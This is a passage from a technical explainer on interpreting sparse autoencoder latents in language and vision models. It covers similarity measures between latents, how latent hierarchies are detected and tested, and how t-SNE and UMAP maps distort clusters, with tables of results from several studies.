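The measures so far compare two latents, but Bolik and colleagues compared words. They placed each word in the sentence "This is a …", recorded its active latents, and measured the similarity of two words by the Jaccard overlap between their sets of active latents. They then clustered the words into as many groups as there were human categories, such as birds.

Bolik and colleagues scored the match with human categories by adjusted mutual information, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for chance. The table compares the scores from the active sets with those from the cosine similarity of the model's ordinary, dense activations, using the best layer for each. Where they tested several SAEs on a model, the table gives the range of scores.

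| Model | Dense activations | Active sets |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 0.471 | 0.379–0.463 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.488 | 0.391–0.470 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.438 | 0.367–0.466 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.441 | 0.357–0.461 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.397 | 0.271–0.444 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.304 | 0.217–0.218 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.429 | 0.295–0.297 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.311 | 0.289 |

Overall, the active sets matched human categories no better than dense activations did. The best SAE beat the dense activations in the three largest Gemma models, but choosing the best of six gave it an advantage. Within each Gemma model and width, the SAE with the highest L0 always scored best, so an SAE's sparsity affects how well its active sets match human categories.

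Active sets also failed to capture typicality, such as the judgement that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. Their rankings were essentially uncorrelated with human ones. The same was true of dense activations, so the SAEs may just reflect how the model represents these words.

Bolik and colleagues then put up to five adjectives in front of a noun. Typically, 20 to 60% of the latents active on the noun alone switched off, and more switched off as adjectives were added. Some loss is unavoidable in a TopK SAE, because each new latent displaces an old one, but the loss also occurred in SAEs without a fixed limit on active latents.

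The losses were broadly similar in Matryoshka SAEs, which reduce absorption, so absorption seems unlikely to be the main cause, even though a "yellow shovel" latent could fire in place of a "shovel" latent. Bolik and colleagues also doubt that interference between overlapping directions can explain losses this large. In the middle layers, about 60% of the lost latents had been active in an earlier layer, usually on the noun. The model may therefore have already used some of the missing information before the layer where the SAE is applied.

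Active sets are more stable under simpler conditions. On artificial data with known features that occurred independently, the active set for two features together closely matched the union of the sets for each feature alone, if the SAE was wide enough. In real text, an analyst who uses an active set as a unit should check how much of it remains after a harmless change of wording.

### Choosing a measure

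Decoder cosine is a good first check for whether a wider SAE has split one latent into several. The analyst should then check when the resulting latents fire, because latents split from the same one should rarely fire on the same token. Decoder cosine will miss some cases of absorption, because an absorbing latent, such as one for "short", may point only slightly along the parent latent's direction.

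Co-firing is useful for finding which latents are active together in a particular kind of text. The window should match the question, so an analyst should count co-firing by token to study how latents combine on a single word, but can count it by document to study topics. The overlap coefficient and masked cosine are better than Jaccard overlap for finding a parent latent and its children, although all three miss a child that has completely absorbed its parent. Labels are most useful for finding latents to examine, and the analyst should then read the passages where those latents fire.

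If the analyst plans to change the model's behaviour, the comparison should include what the latents do to its output. Suvorikova and colleagues define a causal similarity that compares the changes in output when each latent is removed. If the later layers respond linearly, it equals

activation similarity × cosine of the two output effects

Two latents with almost identical decoder directions can have opposite effects if the part they share has no effect on later layers. Split siblings that never fire together have a causal similarity of zero, even if they push the output in exactly the same direction. To find out whether one sibling could replace the other, an analyst should therefore measure the cosine of their output effects separately.

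## Do latents form a hierarchy, and does hierarchical clustering find it?

Some latents do form small hierarchies, in which a broad latent fires whenever one of several more specific latents does. Hierarchical clustering is a poor way to find them because it produces a tree from any data, and the tree shows which latents are close together, not which are more general. In studies from 2026, direct searches for parent and child latents turned up mostly shallow hierarchies that often left out more than half of the dictionary.

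### Building and cutting a tree

The usual method is agglomerative clustering. Every latent starts as its own cluster, and at each step the algorithm merges the two closest clusters until only one remains. The distance between two latents can be computed from any similarity measure, for example as 1 minus their decoder cosine. A linkage rule defines the distance between two clusters. Single linkage uses the closest pair of members, one from each cluster. Complete linkage uses the farthest pair, and average linkage uses the mean distance over all such pairs.

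A dendrogram shows the merges as a tree with the latents at its tips. The height of each join is the distance at which the two clusters merged. To get groups, the analyst cuts the tree at a chosen height and keeps the clusters that exist at that height.

For four points on a line, at 0, 1, 2.1 and 3.3, single and complete linkage both begin by merging 0 and 1, at a height of 1. Under single linkage, 2.1 then joins them at a height of 1.1, its distance from the nearest member, and 3.3 joins at a height of 1.2. A cut at 1.5 therefore gives one cluster. Complete linkage uses the distance to the farthest member, which is 2.1 for the third point, so that point merges with 3.3 instead, at a height of 1.2. The two pairs merge only at a height of 3.3, so the same cut gives two clusters.

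Single linkage and complete linkage can give different clusters without either being wrong. Single linkage lets a chain of close neighbours connect distant points, while complete linkage keeps clusters compact but can separate close neighbours, such as the points 1 and 2.1. If several latents cover successive arcs of a circle, single linkage will tend to put them all in one cluster, and complete linkage will tend to cut the circle into pieces.

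### Testing the tree

Clustering *n* latents always takes *n* − 1 merges, so the algorithm returns a complete tree even for random directions. The tree is therefore not evidence that the latents form a hierarchy. Branches that are easy to label aren't evidence either, because any method that groups similar latents will produce some groups that are easy to label.

One test is the cophenetic correlation, which measures how well the tree preserves the original distances. For each pair of latents, the analyst takes the distance between them and the height at which they first share a cluster, then correlates the two across all pairs. A value of 1 means the heights match the distances up to a change of scale.

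The four points on the line have a cophenetic correlation of 0.58 under single linkage and 0.63 under complete linkage, although they are almost evenly spaced and have no obvious hierarchy. If latents form ten tight clusters that are all equally far apart, the correlation will be nearly perfect even though there is only one level of grouping.

A shuffled control provides a baseline for a tree based on co-firing. The analyst separately shuffles each latent's activations across tokens, then rebuilds the tree. This preserves how often each latent fires but breaks its relationship to the others. If the real tree scores no higher than the shuffled ones, its structure probably comes from the clustering method.

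Beating the shuffled trees only shows that some latents are related, and clusters with no hierarchy would pass too. A stricter control would keep the small groups and shuffle how they relate to one another. The analyst can also check whether the same branches reappear with new text or a different random seed. If latents for the seven days of the week were evenly spaced around a circle, the algorithm would have to merge some neighbours first, so tiny differences would decide whether Monday joins Sunday or Tuesday. Those branches would probably change from one sample to the next.

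### Nearness and parenthood

In a dendrogram, the latents are all at the tips, and the joins above them have no activations or decoder directions. If a dictionary has latents for dogs, corgis and greyhounds, nothing in the dendrogram marks the dog latent as the parent of the other two.

A parent and child relation has a direction. If the child is active, so is the parent, but the parent can be active without the child. An analyst can measure this with the conditional probability

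P(parent active | child active)

If a parent latent fires on 1,000 tokens and its child fires on 50 of them, the probability that the parent fires given that the child does is 1, while the probability that the child fires given that the parent does is 0.05. A dendrogram is built from a single distance for each pair of latents, so it can't represent this difference.

Clustering by decoder direction can miss a parent-child relation entirely. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) describes conditional orthogonality, in which directions from different levels of a hierarchy are at right angles, while directions within a level may overlap. If a parent latent points along p and its child along c, at right angles, their cosine is 0 and clustering by decoder cosine will keep them apart. If the child absorbs the parent's content, it points along (p + c)/√2, and the cosine rises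 to 0.71. Clustering may now join the two, but the parent no longer fires when the child does. A decoder dendrogram is therefore more likely to put a parent next to its child when absorption has stopped them from firing together.

One advantage of dendrograms is that they can group siblings whose parent is missing. In the pet example from Peng and colleagues, a search for a parent of the latents "pet and cat" and "pet and dog" would find nothing. But the two latents have a cosine similarity of 0.5 if the underlying features are at right angles, so a dendrogram could still join them.

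The firing test also produces false positives. *Tree SAE* describes a latent that fired on about 20% of tokens and had no clear meaning, yet met the test for being the parent of most interpretable latents that fired less often. The unrelated child mentioned earlier fired on "Republican" and "Democrat", while its supposed parent fired on words for times, such as "today" and "morning".

To exclude such pairs, *Tree SAE* also requires the parent's and child's decoder directions to point partly along the direction of the child's concept, which it finds by training a probe. In the example with p and c, the child's full concept has the direction p + c. The parent's and child's decoder directions each have a cosine of 0.71 with p + c, even though their cosine with each other is 0.

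### How much of a dictionary is hierarchical?

Some latents match categories in a hierarchy that people built. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with 12,288 latents on each layer of DINOv2, an image model from Meta. They compared the latents with the category tree behind ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. At layer 36, 90 latents each fired on several classes that together made up exactly one branch of the tree, such as woodwind instruments or warships. Matching a small branch is less impressive because the latent has to combine only a few classes. The whale branch, for example, has just two, grey whales and orcas.

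In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) tested how latents relate to one another. They proposed seven requirements for a good hierarchy, each with a measure that needs no human labels.

| Requirement | Measure |
|---|---|
| A latent has a coherent meaning | Similarity of the images that activate it |
| A child is more specific than its parent | Share of links where the child's images are more alike than the parent's |
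| Siblings are related | Similarity between the siblings' top images |
| An active child implies an active parent | Share of the child's firings on which the parent fires |
| The parent is at least as active as the child | Share of joint firings where this holds |
| An active parent usually has an active child | Share of the parent's firings on which any child fires |
| Parent and child activations rise together | Rank correlation between the parent and its most active child |

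The last four describe averages, and exceptions can be reasonable. For example, a model may be more confident that a picture shows an egg than that it shows something related to chickens.

They compared six types of SAE, each with about 6,144 latents. One was an ordinary TopK SAE. Two were Matryoshka SAEs, one that nests dictionaries of different widths and one that has to reconstruct its input at several sparsity levels. The other three were EWG-SAE, which penalizes separate groups of latents by different amounts; Costa and colleagues' matching pursuit SAE, which picks latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before picking the next; and H-SAE, which has a built-in hierarchy.

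For every type except H-SAE, Grandien and colleagues had to construct the hierarchy after training. They linked a child to a parent if at least 90% of the child's total activation occurred while the parent was also active. They then removed small fragments, latents with implausibly many children, and direct links that a longer path made redundant. The table shows the share of each dictionary that remained, for SAEs trained on image representations from CLIP (which learned from captioned images), DINOv2, and Google's Gemma 4 E2B.

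| SAE type | CLIP | DINOv2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 35% | 14% | 14% |
| EWG-SAE | 16% | 8% | 18% |
| Matryoshka, nested widths | 16% | 7% | 10% |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | 54% | 32% | 47% |
| Matching pursuit | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| H-SAE | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The figure for H-SAE is 100% by design. The matching pursuit SAE probably scores so low because subtracting each latent's contribution makes similar latents less likely to fire together, and the graph depends on latents firing together.

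Most of the hierarchies had two levels. On CLIP, the Matryoshka SAE with nested sparsity had 1,147 latents at the third level or below, and no other SAE type had more than about 80. But about 1,700 of its latents, mostly at the lower levels, had a sibling with a Jaccard overlap above 0.5, so part of that depth may come from near-duplicates rather than finer concepts.

The ordinary TopK SAE did well on the requirements about meaning, since its parents were usually more general than their children and its siblings were related. The measure of generality seems sound, since it scored 0.94 out of 1 on ImageNet's category tree. The activations were much less consistent, and Grandien and colleagues identify absorption as a central cause.

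In hard absorption, the parent switches off when the child is active. The 90% rule excludes pairs where this happens often, so hard absorption causes missing links instead of low scores. But it can't explain all the missing links. The Matryoshka SAE with nested widths is meant to reduce absorption, yet its graph was smaller than the TopK SAE's on all three encoders.

In soft absorption, both latents stay active, but the parent weakens as the child strengthens, as in the partial absorption described earlier. Parent and child activations were positively correlated on average in every SAE type with a graph, but each type also had many families where the correlation was negative. Using a dog latent's activation to measure how strongly the model represents "dog" could therefore give a lower reading for an obvious corgi than for a doubtful one.

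The comparison between SAE types held up when Grandien and colleagues changed the 90% threshold. However, all their data came from images, so the percentages may not apply to text.

### H-SAE's built-in hierarchy

If training doesn't produce a clean hierarchy, researchers can build one into the SAE's architecture. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) introduces H-SAE, which is based on an earlier finding that language models represent a specific concept as a general direction plus a refinement. For example, "corgi" is "dog" plus whatever distinguishes a corgi from other dogs.

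H-SAE has an ordinary TopK SAE at the top, and each of its latents has a small SAE of its own. The small SAE works in a subspace of a few dimensions and runs only when its parent is active. It can activate at most one child. The reconstruction is

x̂ = Σ (zⱼdⱼ + rⱼ)

where the sum runs over the active parents, zⱼdⱼ is the contribution of parent *j*, and rⱼ is the refinement from its active child. An extra term in the loss penalizes the error of the parents' reconstruction on its own, so that the parents have to be useful without their children.

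Muchane and colleagues trained H-SAEs on a billion activations from Gemma 2 2B. The H-SAEs reconstructed activations better than an ordinary SAE with the same number of top-level latents, and they showed less absorption on the first-letter task. Their parents were also more consistent across languages: when the same text appeared in English and French, about 3.8 of the eight most active parents matched, compared with 3.1 of the eight most active latents in an ordinary SAE. One parent fired on marriage and had children for divorce, engagement and marriage itself.

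On images, by contrast, Grandien and colleagues found that H-SAE's parents were typically *more* specific than their children, and many of the children had no clear meaning. One parent responded to kitchens and living rooms, but its children had no obvious connection to either.

The two studies don't directly contradict each other, since they used different data and the image version had only 361 parents, compared with thousands in the language versions. But Muchane and colleagues supported their claim about meaning mainly with examples, and they chose ones in which the children were strongly active. H-SAE also guarantees that a child fires only with its parent, so their firing together isn't evidence that the child belongs under that parent. The researcher also fixes the number of children per parent, so "dog" and "marriage" must have the same number.

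### Latents with several parents

H-SAE and Tree SAE give each latent at most one parent, which is too restrictive for a latent that depends on several broader ones. *When Trees Are Not Enough* (Shen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a latent for appellants in lawsuits. Its method, AG-SAE, assigned this latent three parents, of which a tree could keep only one. The parents were latents for appellate language, for words such as "appeal" and "appellant", and for the parties to a case.

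AG-SAE tests a whole set of parents together. It first checks that all of them are usually active when the child is. It then compares the child's contribution to the reconstruction with the parents' combined contribution:

S = 1 − (mean squared difference between the two) / (mean squared size of the child's contribution)

Suppose a latent for blue squares contributes *b* + *s* + *e*, where *b* is blue, *s* is square, *e* is specific to blue squares, and all three are orthogonal unit vectors. If the two parents contribute *b* and *s*, only *e* is left over, so S = 1 − 1/3 ≈ 0.67. With blue as the only parent, S is 0.33, and with no parents it is 0. AG-SAE accepts a set of parents only if it beats, by a margin, every smaller set within it and every rival set of the same size.

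The child must also improve the reconstruction beyond what its parents achieve. A latent that contributed only b + s would get a perfect score of 1 but fail this requirement, because its parents already supply b + s.

However, the formula misses some real parents. If a child's direction is at right angles to its parents' directions, S is negative, so the child scores better with no parents. AG-SAE can therefore only detect children that still carry some of their parents' content, and would miss the clean parent and child along p and c.

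AG-SAE then uses the graph to retrain the dictionary, partly by moving shared content from children back to their parents, and repeats the search. In a separate experiment on a fixed SAE, one round of this transfer cut the share of absorbed content on a first-letter test from 42% to 28%.

Shen and colleagues first tested AG-SAE on artificial data with 24 features, of which eight had no parents, eight had one and eight had two. It found the correct parents for all 24 and rejected all 32 decoys. Tree SAE and another single-parent method each found the correct parent for two of the eight features that had one, and neither could represent a feature with two parents. An ordinary SAE recovered all 24 features perfectly, which shows that a dictionary can be correct without representing how its latents are related.

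The AG-SAE trained on Gemma 2 2B had 30,720 latents divided among four dictionaries of different widths. About 65% of the latents had neither parents nor children. Of the 7,091 with parents, 1,670 (24%) had more than one. That share was similar on biomedical text, at 25%, and higher in Qwen3.5 2B, at 33%.

Dictionary width did not reliably indicate which latent was the parent. In about 72% of links, the parent came from the narrower dictionary, as the usual account of feature splitting would suggest, but in 28% it came from the wider one.

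The appellant latent also shows how hard it can be to tell a child from a composite. It fired on 484 tokens, and its three parents were all active together on 448. These sets share 442 tokens, so the latent is almost a detector for the three parents firing together. Adding it to the parents reduced the reconstruction error by only about 6% of the activations' squared size, so most of what it represents may already be in them.

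Shen and colleagues tested samples of the links on new text, checking whether the parents predicted the child, whether the child added anything, and whether a language model rated the relation as sensible from the labels. About 70% of AG-SAE's relations passed all three tests, compared with 41% when they searched for parent sets in an ordinary SAE. The first two tests are close to AG-SAE's rules for choosing parents, so the language model's ratings are more independent evidence. The language model accepted 75% of the relations with several parents, compared with 58% for the ordinary SAE.

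Only 19% of Tree SAE's relations passed all three tests, although the method had clearly outperformed competing methods in its own paper's evaluation. H-SAE also did much better in the work that introduced it than in later tests. AG-SAE's lead is promising, but it needs the same kind of outside check.

### Labelling a branch instead of its leaves

A branch of a dendrogram has no activation of its own, so an analyst who labels it must also decide when it counts as active. If a branch counts as active whenever any of its latents is, one misplaced latent can change what the branch detects. For example, grouping the political child with the "time" latent would make a "time" branch active on the word "Republican".

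In a graph of parent and child latents, using the parent's label and activation for the whole branch is risky because absorption can keep the parent from firing when a child does. Counting the children's firings too helps only if the children really belong to the parent.

A branch label can also hide what the leaves have in common. In the CLIP hierarchy, one parent covered swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards, apparently because CLIP learned from captions that use the word "pool". A reader who saw only the label "pool" would probably assume every leaf involved water. Another branch, labelled "birds", included angels.

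If latents can have several parents, the appellant latent belongs to three branches, so adding up the branch sizes counts it three times. A summary that lists only branches would also leave out the 65% of AG-SAE's latents on Gemma that had no links.

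## What do t-SNE and UMAP pictures of latents show, and what do they distort?

A t-SNE or UMAP picture plots each latent as a point in two dimensions, so that similar latents tend to land near one another. The picture is a good way to find latents worth reading about, but it is weak evidence about how tight a cluster is, how far apart two clusters are, or how many clusters there are. This matters for the choice of unit because the groups of points in the picture are easy to circle, label and count.

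### How t-SNE places points

t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) begins by turning distances into affinities. If xᵢ is the decoder direction of latent *i*, its affinity for latent *j* is

p(j|i) = exp(−‖xⱼ − xᵢ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σ exp(−‖xₖ − xᵢ‖² / 2σᵢ²)

where the sum runs over every latent *k* other than *i*. Each latent's affinities therefore add up to 1. The bandwidth σᵢ controls how quickly they fall with distance, and t-SNE gives every latent its own bandwidth. It picks the value that produces a perplexity set by the analyst. Perplexity is roughly the number of neighbours that count, so affinities spread evenly over 30 latents have a perplexity of 30. (Formally, it is 2 to the power of their entropy in bits.)

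For a map of *n* latents, t-SNE combines the affinities in the two directions:

Pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n

Each latent also has a position yᵢ on the page. The affinity Qᵢⱼ between two positions is 1/(1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²), divided by the sum of that quantity over all pairs. t-SNE moves the points around to lower the loss

KL(P‖Q) = Σ Pᵢⱼ log(Pᵢⱼ / Qᵢⱼ)

A pair with a high P and a low Q adds a lot to this loss, so minimising it pulls close neighbours together. A pair with P near zero adds almost nothing, but unrelated latents are still pushed apart because the Q values must sum to 1, and any share that goes to unrelated pairs leaves less for real neighbours.

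### How UMAP places points

UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection) starts from a graph. van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025), in *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, describe both algorithms as having a first phase that models which points are related and a second that lays them out with attraction and repulsion. In UMAP's first phase, each latent gets links to its *k* nearest neighbours, where *k* is a setting called n_neighbors, 15 by default. The link from *i* to *j* has the weight

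w(j|i) = exp(−(dᵢⱼ − ρᵢ) / σᵢ)

Here dᵢⱼ is the distance between latents *i* and *j*, ρᵢ is the distance from *i* to its nearest neighbour, and UMAP adjusts σᵢ so that the weights from each latent add up to log₂ *k*. UMAP then merges the links from *i* to *j* and from *j* to *i* into one.

UMAP's layout phase pulls linked latents together and pushes other pairs apart. *Neural manifold analysis of brain circuit dynamics in health and disease* describes the objective as minimizing the cross-entropy between the original graph and its low-dimensional counterpart. The min_dist setting controls how closely UMAP may pack points. A small value produces dense clumps, so the tightness of an island depends partly on the value the analyst chose. A small n_neighbors tends to break the map into fragments, while a large one brings out broader groupings.

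### Density, gaps and long distances

Because t-SNE adjusts the bandwidth for each latent, a tight family of latents and one five times as spread out can appear as clusters of equal size. For example, if a latent has two neighbours at distances of 0.1 and 0.2, then with a bandwidth of 0.1 its affinities for them are about 0.82 and 0.18. A latent with neighbours at 0.5 and 1 has exactly the same affinities with a bandwidth of 0.5. *InfoClus* (Lai, Heiter and colleagues, 2025) describes this as factoring out differences in density, and also notes that the axes of such a map have no interpretation.

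UMAP discards density in a similar way. It subtracts ρᵢ, the distance from a latent to its nearest neighbour, from each of that latent's neighbour distances, so the link to the nearest neighbour always has a weight of 1, however distant that neighbour is. A latent unlike anything else in the dictionary is therefore still pulled towards some group.

Long distances in a t-SNE picture are unreliable because doubling the gap between two unrelated, well-separated clusters barely changes the loss. Q also falls slowly as distance grows, so a moderate distance in the original space can become a much larger one on the page.

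A two-dimensional plot also can't show more than three points all the same distance from one another, whereas eleven San Francisco latents could easily be equally similar in a space with hundreds of dimensions. *Cluster and then Embed* (Coda, Arias-Castro and Mishne, 2025) gives an example with ten clusters in ten dimensions, every pair equally far apart. t-SNE drew some of the clusters in a ring around the others. An analyst might take the inner clusters for more central concepts, although no cluster was more central in the data.

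The loss has many local minima, so different starting positions can lead to different final maps. If the points start at random positions, the arrangement of the clusters relative to one another is meaningless. t-SNE usually begins with early exaggeration, a stage that strengthens the attraction between neighbours. Coda and colleagues explain that this stage approximates spectral clustering. If the data are only weakly clustered, t-SNE has to leave this stage early or it can form false clusters.

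Initializing t-SNE or UMAP with the first two principal components often gives a better overall arrangement. It also makes the picture more reproducible, but this doesn't show that the picture is accurate, because the same distortions can appear in every run.

### The exaggeration theorem

Earlier theory had shown that well-separated, roughly spherical clusters produce well-separated islands in t-SNE. Someone reading a map needs to infer in the other direction, from islands to clusters. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) proved in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that well-separated islands can come from data with almost no cluster structure.

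They measure cluster strength mainly by the silhouette score. For each point, let *a* be its average distance to the rest of its own cluster and *b* its average distance to the nearest other cluster. Its score is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

which is near 1 for a strong cluster and near 0 for a negligible one. The score for a dataset is the average over its points.

The theorem applies to any dataset divided into clusters of at least two points and any number ε between 0 and 1. It states that there is a second dataset with ε times the silhouette score of the first but the same possible t-SNE maps at every perplexity. A "possible map" is any layout where the gradient of the loss is zero, so the optimizer could stop there. One corollary is that a map with a perfect silhouette score of 1 can come from data with any score between 0 and 1.

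Bergam and colleagues build the second dataset by adding the same constant *C* to the squared distance between every pair of points. This multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator in the affinity formula by exp(−C/2σᵢ²), so the factor cancels and leaves the affinities unchanged. A large *C* makes all the distances nearly equal but preserves their order.

For decoder directions of length 1, the squared distance is 2 − 2cos, so adding a constant to every squared distance and then rescaling the vectors back to length 1 multiplies every cosine by the same factor. Suppose the latents in each cluster have cosines of 0.8 with one another and 0 with all other latents, which gives a silhouette score of 0.55. If every 0.8 becomes 0.08, the score falls to 0.04, but the possible t-SNE maps are the same. UMAP's graph is also unchanged if the analyst uses cosine distance (1 − cos), because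 shrinking all the cosines shrinks every difference dᵢⱼ − ρᵢ in proportion, and σᵢ shrinks to match.

However, the second dataset may need as many as *n* − 1 dimensions for *n* points. GPT-2 small's activations have 768 dimensions, so the construction works for a map of a few hundred of its latents but not for a whole dictionary of tens of thousands. The theorem shows only that you can't tell from the map whether the data are weakly clustered, not that typical data are.

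Bergam and colleagues tried the construction on measurements from 2,638 blood cells. The altered data had far weaker clusters but produced an almost indistinguishable t-SNE map. The UMAP plots of the two datasets also had similar islands, though in different positions. Many analysts run principal component analysis before t-SNE, which breaks the exact equivalence, but in the tests, datasets with very different cluster strengths still gave similar pictures.

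A second theorem shows that any two maps t-SNE can produce for a given number of points can come from two datasets with almost identical distances. Bergam and colleagues took 200 points that were all the same distance apart and changed the squared distances by at most 1%. Depending on the changes, t-SNE and UMAP each produced very different pictures. Maps of latents may be unstable in the same way, because most pairs of decoder directions are nearly at right angles and so are almost the same distance apart.

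### Hubs and outliers

A single extra point can hide real clusters in a t-SNE plot. Bergam and colleagues sampled 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE separated the clusters clearly. They then added one point at the mean of the others. In so many dimensions, this point was the nearest neighbour of most of the dataset, so t-SNE gave it much of the other points' affinity, and the two clusters were no longer visible. UMAP was less sensitive to one such point, but adding several changed its clusters considerably. A very general latent that is close to many others could plausibly have the same effect.

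t-SNE tends to hide outliers. Each point's affinities add up to 1 no matter how isolated it is, so some neighbours always pull it in. Bergam and colleagues prove that in a large t-SNE map, no single point can lie further from the other points than about 3.3 times their diameter, as long as those points span at least one unit. In practice, outliers rarely lay further away than 0.2 times the diameter.

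In a sample of 5,050 financial transactions, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the fraudulent transactions in with the rest, while a plot of the first two principal components separated most of them. A safety researcher looking for a latent unlike any other should therefore not expect it to appear isolated on a map.

### The dispute over cell data

The most detailed argument against these maps comes from single-cell genomics, where researchers measure the activity of thousands of genes in each cell and plot the cells with t-SNE or UMAP. Chari and Pachter (2023) argue in *The specious art of single-cell genomics* that these maps do more harm than good, even for exploration.

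One study compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours on the map with its 30 nearest in the full gene data. The average Jaccard distance (1 minus the Jaccard overlap) was consistently above 0.7. At 0.7, a cell keeps about 14 of its 30 neighbours. The study also ranked cell types by how close they were to one another, and the rankings on the map had a correlation of at most 0.4 with the original rankings. In groups of cells that were originally about equally far apart, the ratio of the largest distance to the smallest rose by a factor of 4 to 200 on the map.

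Some distortion is unavoidable in two dimensions. According to a mathematical result cited by Chari and Pachter, keeping every distance among 10,000 cells accurate to within 20% would take at least 1,842 dimensions.

In one of their examples, they merged two pancreas datasets in two different ways. In the full data, the cells from the two sources mixed about equally well with either method. But on the UMAP maps, one method seemed to mix them well and the other seemed to leave them apart. The same distortion could mislead an analyst who plots two SAE dictionaries together to see whether they share latents.

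Chari and Pachter also built a method called Picasso, which forces data into any shape, such as an elephant. On two measures of how well distances between and within cell types survive, the elephant scored as well as t-SNE and UMAP or better. Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced this result but objected that both measures concern distances, which t-SNE and UMAP aren't designed to preserve. They added measures of neighbourhoods and cell types on three datasets:

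| Measure | t-SNE and UMAP | Elephant and two principal components |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness on the map predicts cell type | above 90% | below 62% |
| Ten nearest neighbours preserved | 15–40% | below 5% |

The two sides report fairly similar figures, and both find that a map loses more than half of a cell's nearest neighbours. Lause and colleagues add that the cells that replace them usually come from nearby in the original space and have the same cell type. A map can therefore support a statement such as "this region is mostly immune cells" but not "this cell's closest relative is that one".

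The two papers disagree more directly about whether the maps keep cell types apart. Chari and Pachter found that a cell's neighbours on the map predicted its type less accurately than its neighbours in higher-dimensional versions of the data, while Lause and colleagues found that they predicted it as well or better. The two tests used different datasets and numbers of neighbours (50 and 10). The cell types in the second test also came from earlier clustering, which could favour methods that produce clusters. Lause and colleagues therefore also tested simulated cells whose true types they knew, and t-SNE and UMAP again separated the types. This is good evidence that the maps can show real clusters, but it doesn't test whether they also show false ones.

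Lause and colleagues also found much higher silhouette scores on the maps than in the original gene data. They suggest that distances in the original space are a poor guide because it has so many dimensions. The scores may also be higher because t-SNE can raise them even for weak clusters, as the exaggeration theorem shows. Bergam and colleagues accept that ignoring a constant added to all the distances may help t-SNE filter out noise.

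Both sides agree that t-SNE and UMAP maps distort distances and that nobody should use their coordinates for further calculations. Lause and colleagues still recommend the maps for forming hypotheses, which researchers must then test in the original data.

### Maps of latents

In early work on SAEs, Bricken and colleagues put the decoder directions from three dictionaries of different widths on a single UMAP and saw tight clusters for base64, Arabic script and many other contexts. They concluded that the map "confirms" that the clusters they had noticed by reading exist in the dictionary's geometry, with small angles between similar latents.

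The conclusion may well be right, but the map is weak evidence that the angles are small. UMAP uses distances relative to each latent's nearest neighbours, so latents in a tight cluster are closer to one another than to most other latents, though they could still be nearly at right angles.

Combining three dictionaries also makes tight islands more likely. If the same latent appears in all three with little change, its three copies will sit together even if no other latents are similar to it. The map doesn't distinguish these islands from ones caused by feature splitting. An analyst could tell them apart by listing the cosines within each dictionary separately from those between dictionaries.

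In the later work on Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues measured closeness by the cosine similarity of decoder directions and provided an interactive UMAP for readers to explore. This is better than judging closeness from the map, because the measured relationships don't depend on the layout. For example, they found that the latents closest to the Golden Gate Bridge latent were for other San Francisco landmarks, followed by places such as Lake Tahoe and Yosemite and, further away, tourist attractions in other regions, including the Isle of Skye.

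Other observations are read from the layout of a figure. Near a latent for immunology, Templeton and colleagues describe a cluster about weakened immune systems at the top, specific diseases down and to the left, antibodies and vaccines down and to the right, and legal and social immunity "quite separated from the rest" at the bottom. The legal latents plausibly form their own group, and cosines could confirm it, but the width of the gap and the left-right arrangement mean little. The latents shown were also chosen for being close to one central latent, which could therefore act as a hub.

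The latents near one for inner conflict did not form clean clusters. Latents about balancing trade-offs were near those about opposing principles and legal conflict, and relatively far from those about guilt and reluctance. An analyst who needed separate units there would have to draw the boundaries without a principled basis in the map for where to put them.

### Clustering the coordinates of a map

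The risks grow when an algorithm, rather than a reader, uses the map. *Beyond Black Boxes* (Freeman, Shamash and colleagues, 2025) trained an SAE with 192 latents on a transformer that uses activity in a mouse's visual cortex to predict what the mouse is seeing. The mice watched striped patterns that moved in one of eight directions at one of five speeds. The paper described each latent by its responses to the 40 combinations of direction and speed, reduced those 40 numbers to two with UMAP, and clustered the resulting points with HDBSCAN, which groups points in dense regions and leaves scattered points unassigned.

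HDBSCAN relies on density, which UMAP does not preserve, so its clusters partly reflect the choice of n_neighbors and min_dist. Each latent had only 40 numbers, so Freeman and colleagues could have clustered the original responses and compared the results. They also set n_neighbors to 15 for both the SAE's latents and the transformer's own 64 units. That is about 8% of the latents but nearly a quarter of the units, so the two sets of clusters have different granularity.

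Their main finding is that a typical SAE latent responded to 40% of the combinations, compared with 90% for a typical unit of the original transformer. They measured this separately for each latent, so it doesn't depend on the clusters. But the claim that many latents "spontaneously grouped into interpretable categories" does depend on the map.

Applying UMAP before clustering can greatly change the clusters found. In *Refining Neural Activation Patterns for Layer-Level Concept Discovery in Neural Network-Based Receivers*, Tuononen, Vu and colleagues (2025) studied a network that recovers transmitted data from noisy radio signals. They used HDBSCAN to group 40,000 inputs by the activity each caused in a layer called OUT-POST. It found 139 clusters without UMAP and 1,176 after UMAP had reduced the data to five dimensions. The 139 clusters were easier to interpret, with some containing inputs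 at the low or high end of signal quality, while the 1,176 had no clear physical meaning.

The difference was even greater in another layer, B1-PRE. The table gives the number of clusters for several values of HDBSCAN's minimum cluster size.

| Minimum cluster size | UMAP to 5 dimensions | UMAP to 10 dimensions | UMAP to 15 dimensions | No UMAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,014 | 945 | 1,062 | 8 |
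| 7 | 579 | 517 | 526 | 10 |
| 9 | 2 | 371 | 329 | 6 |
| 11 | 236 | 268 | 247 | 2 |

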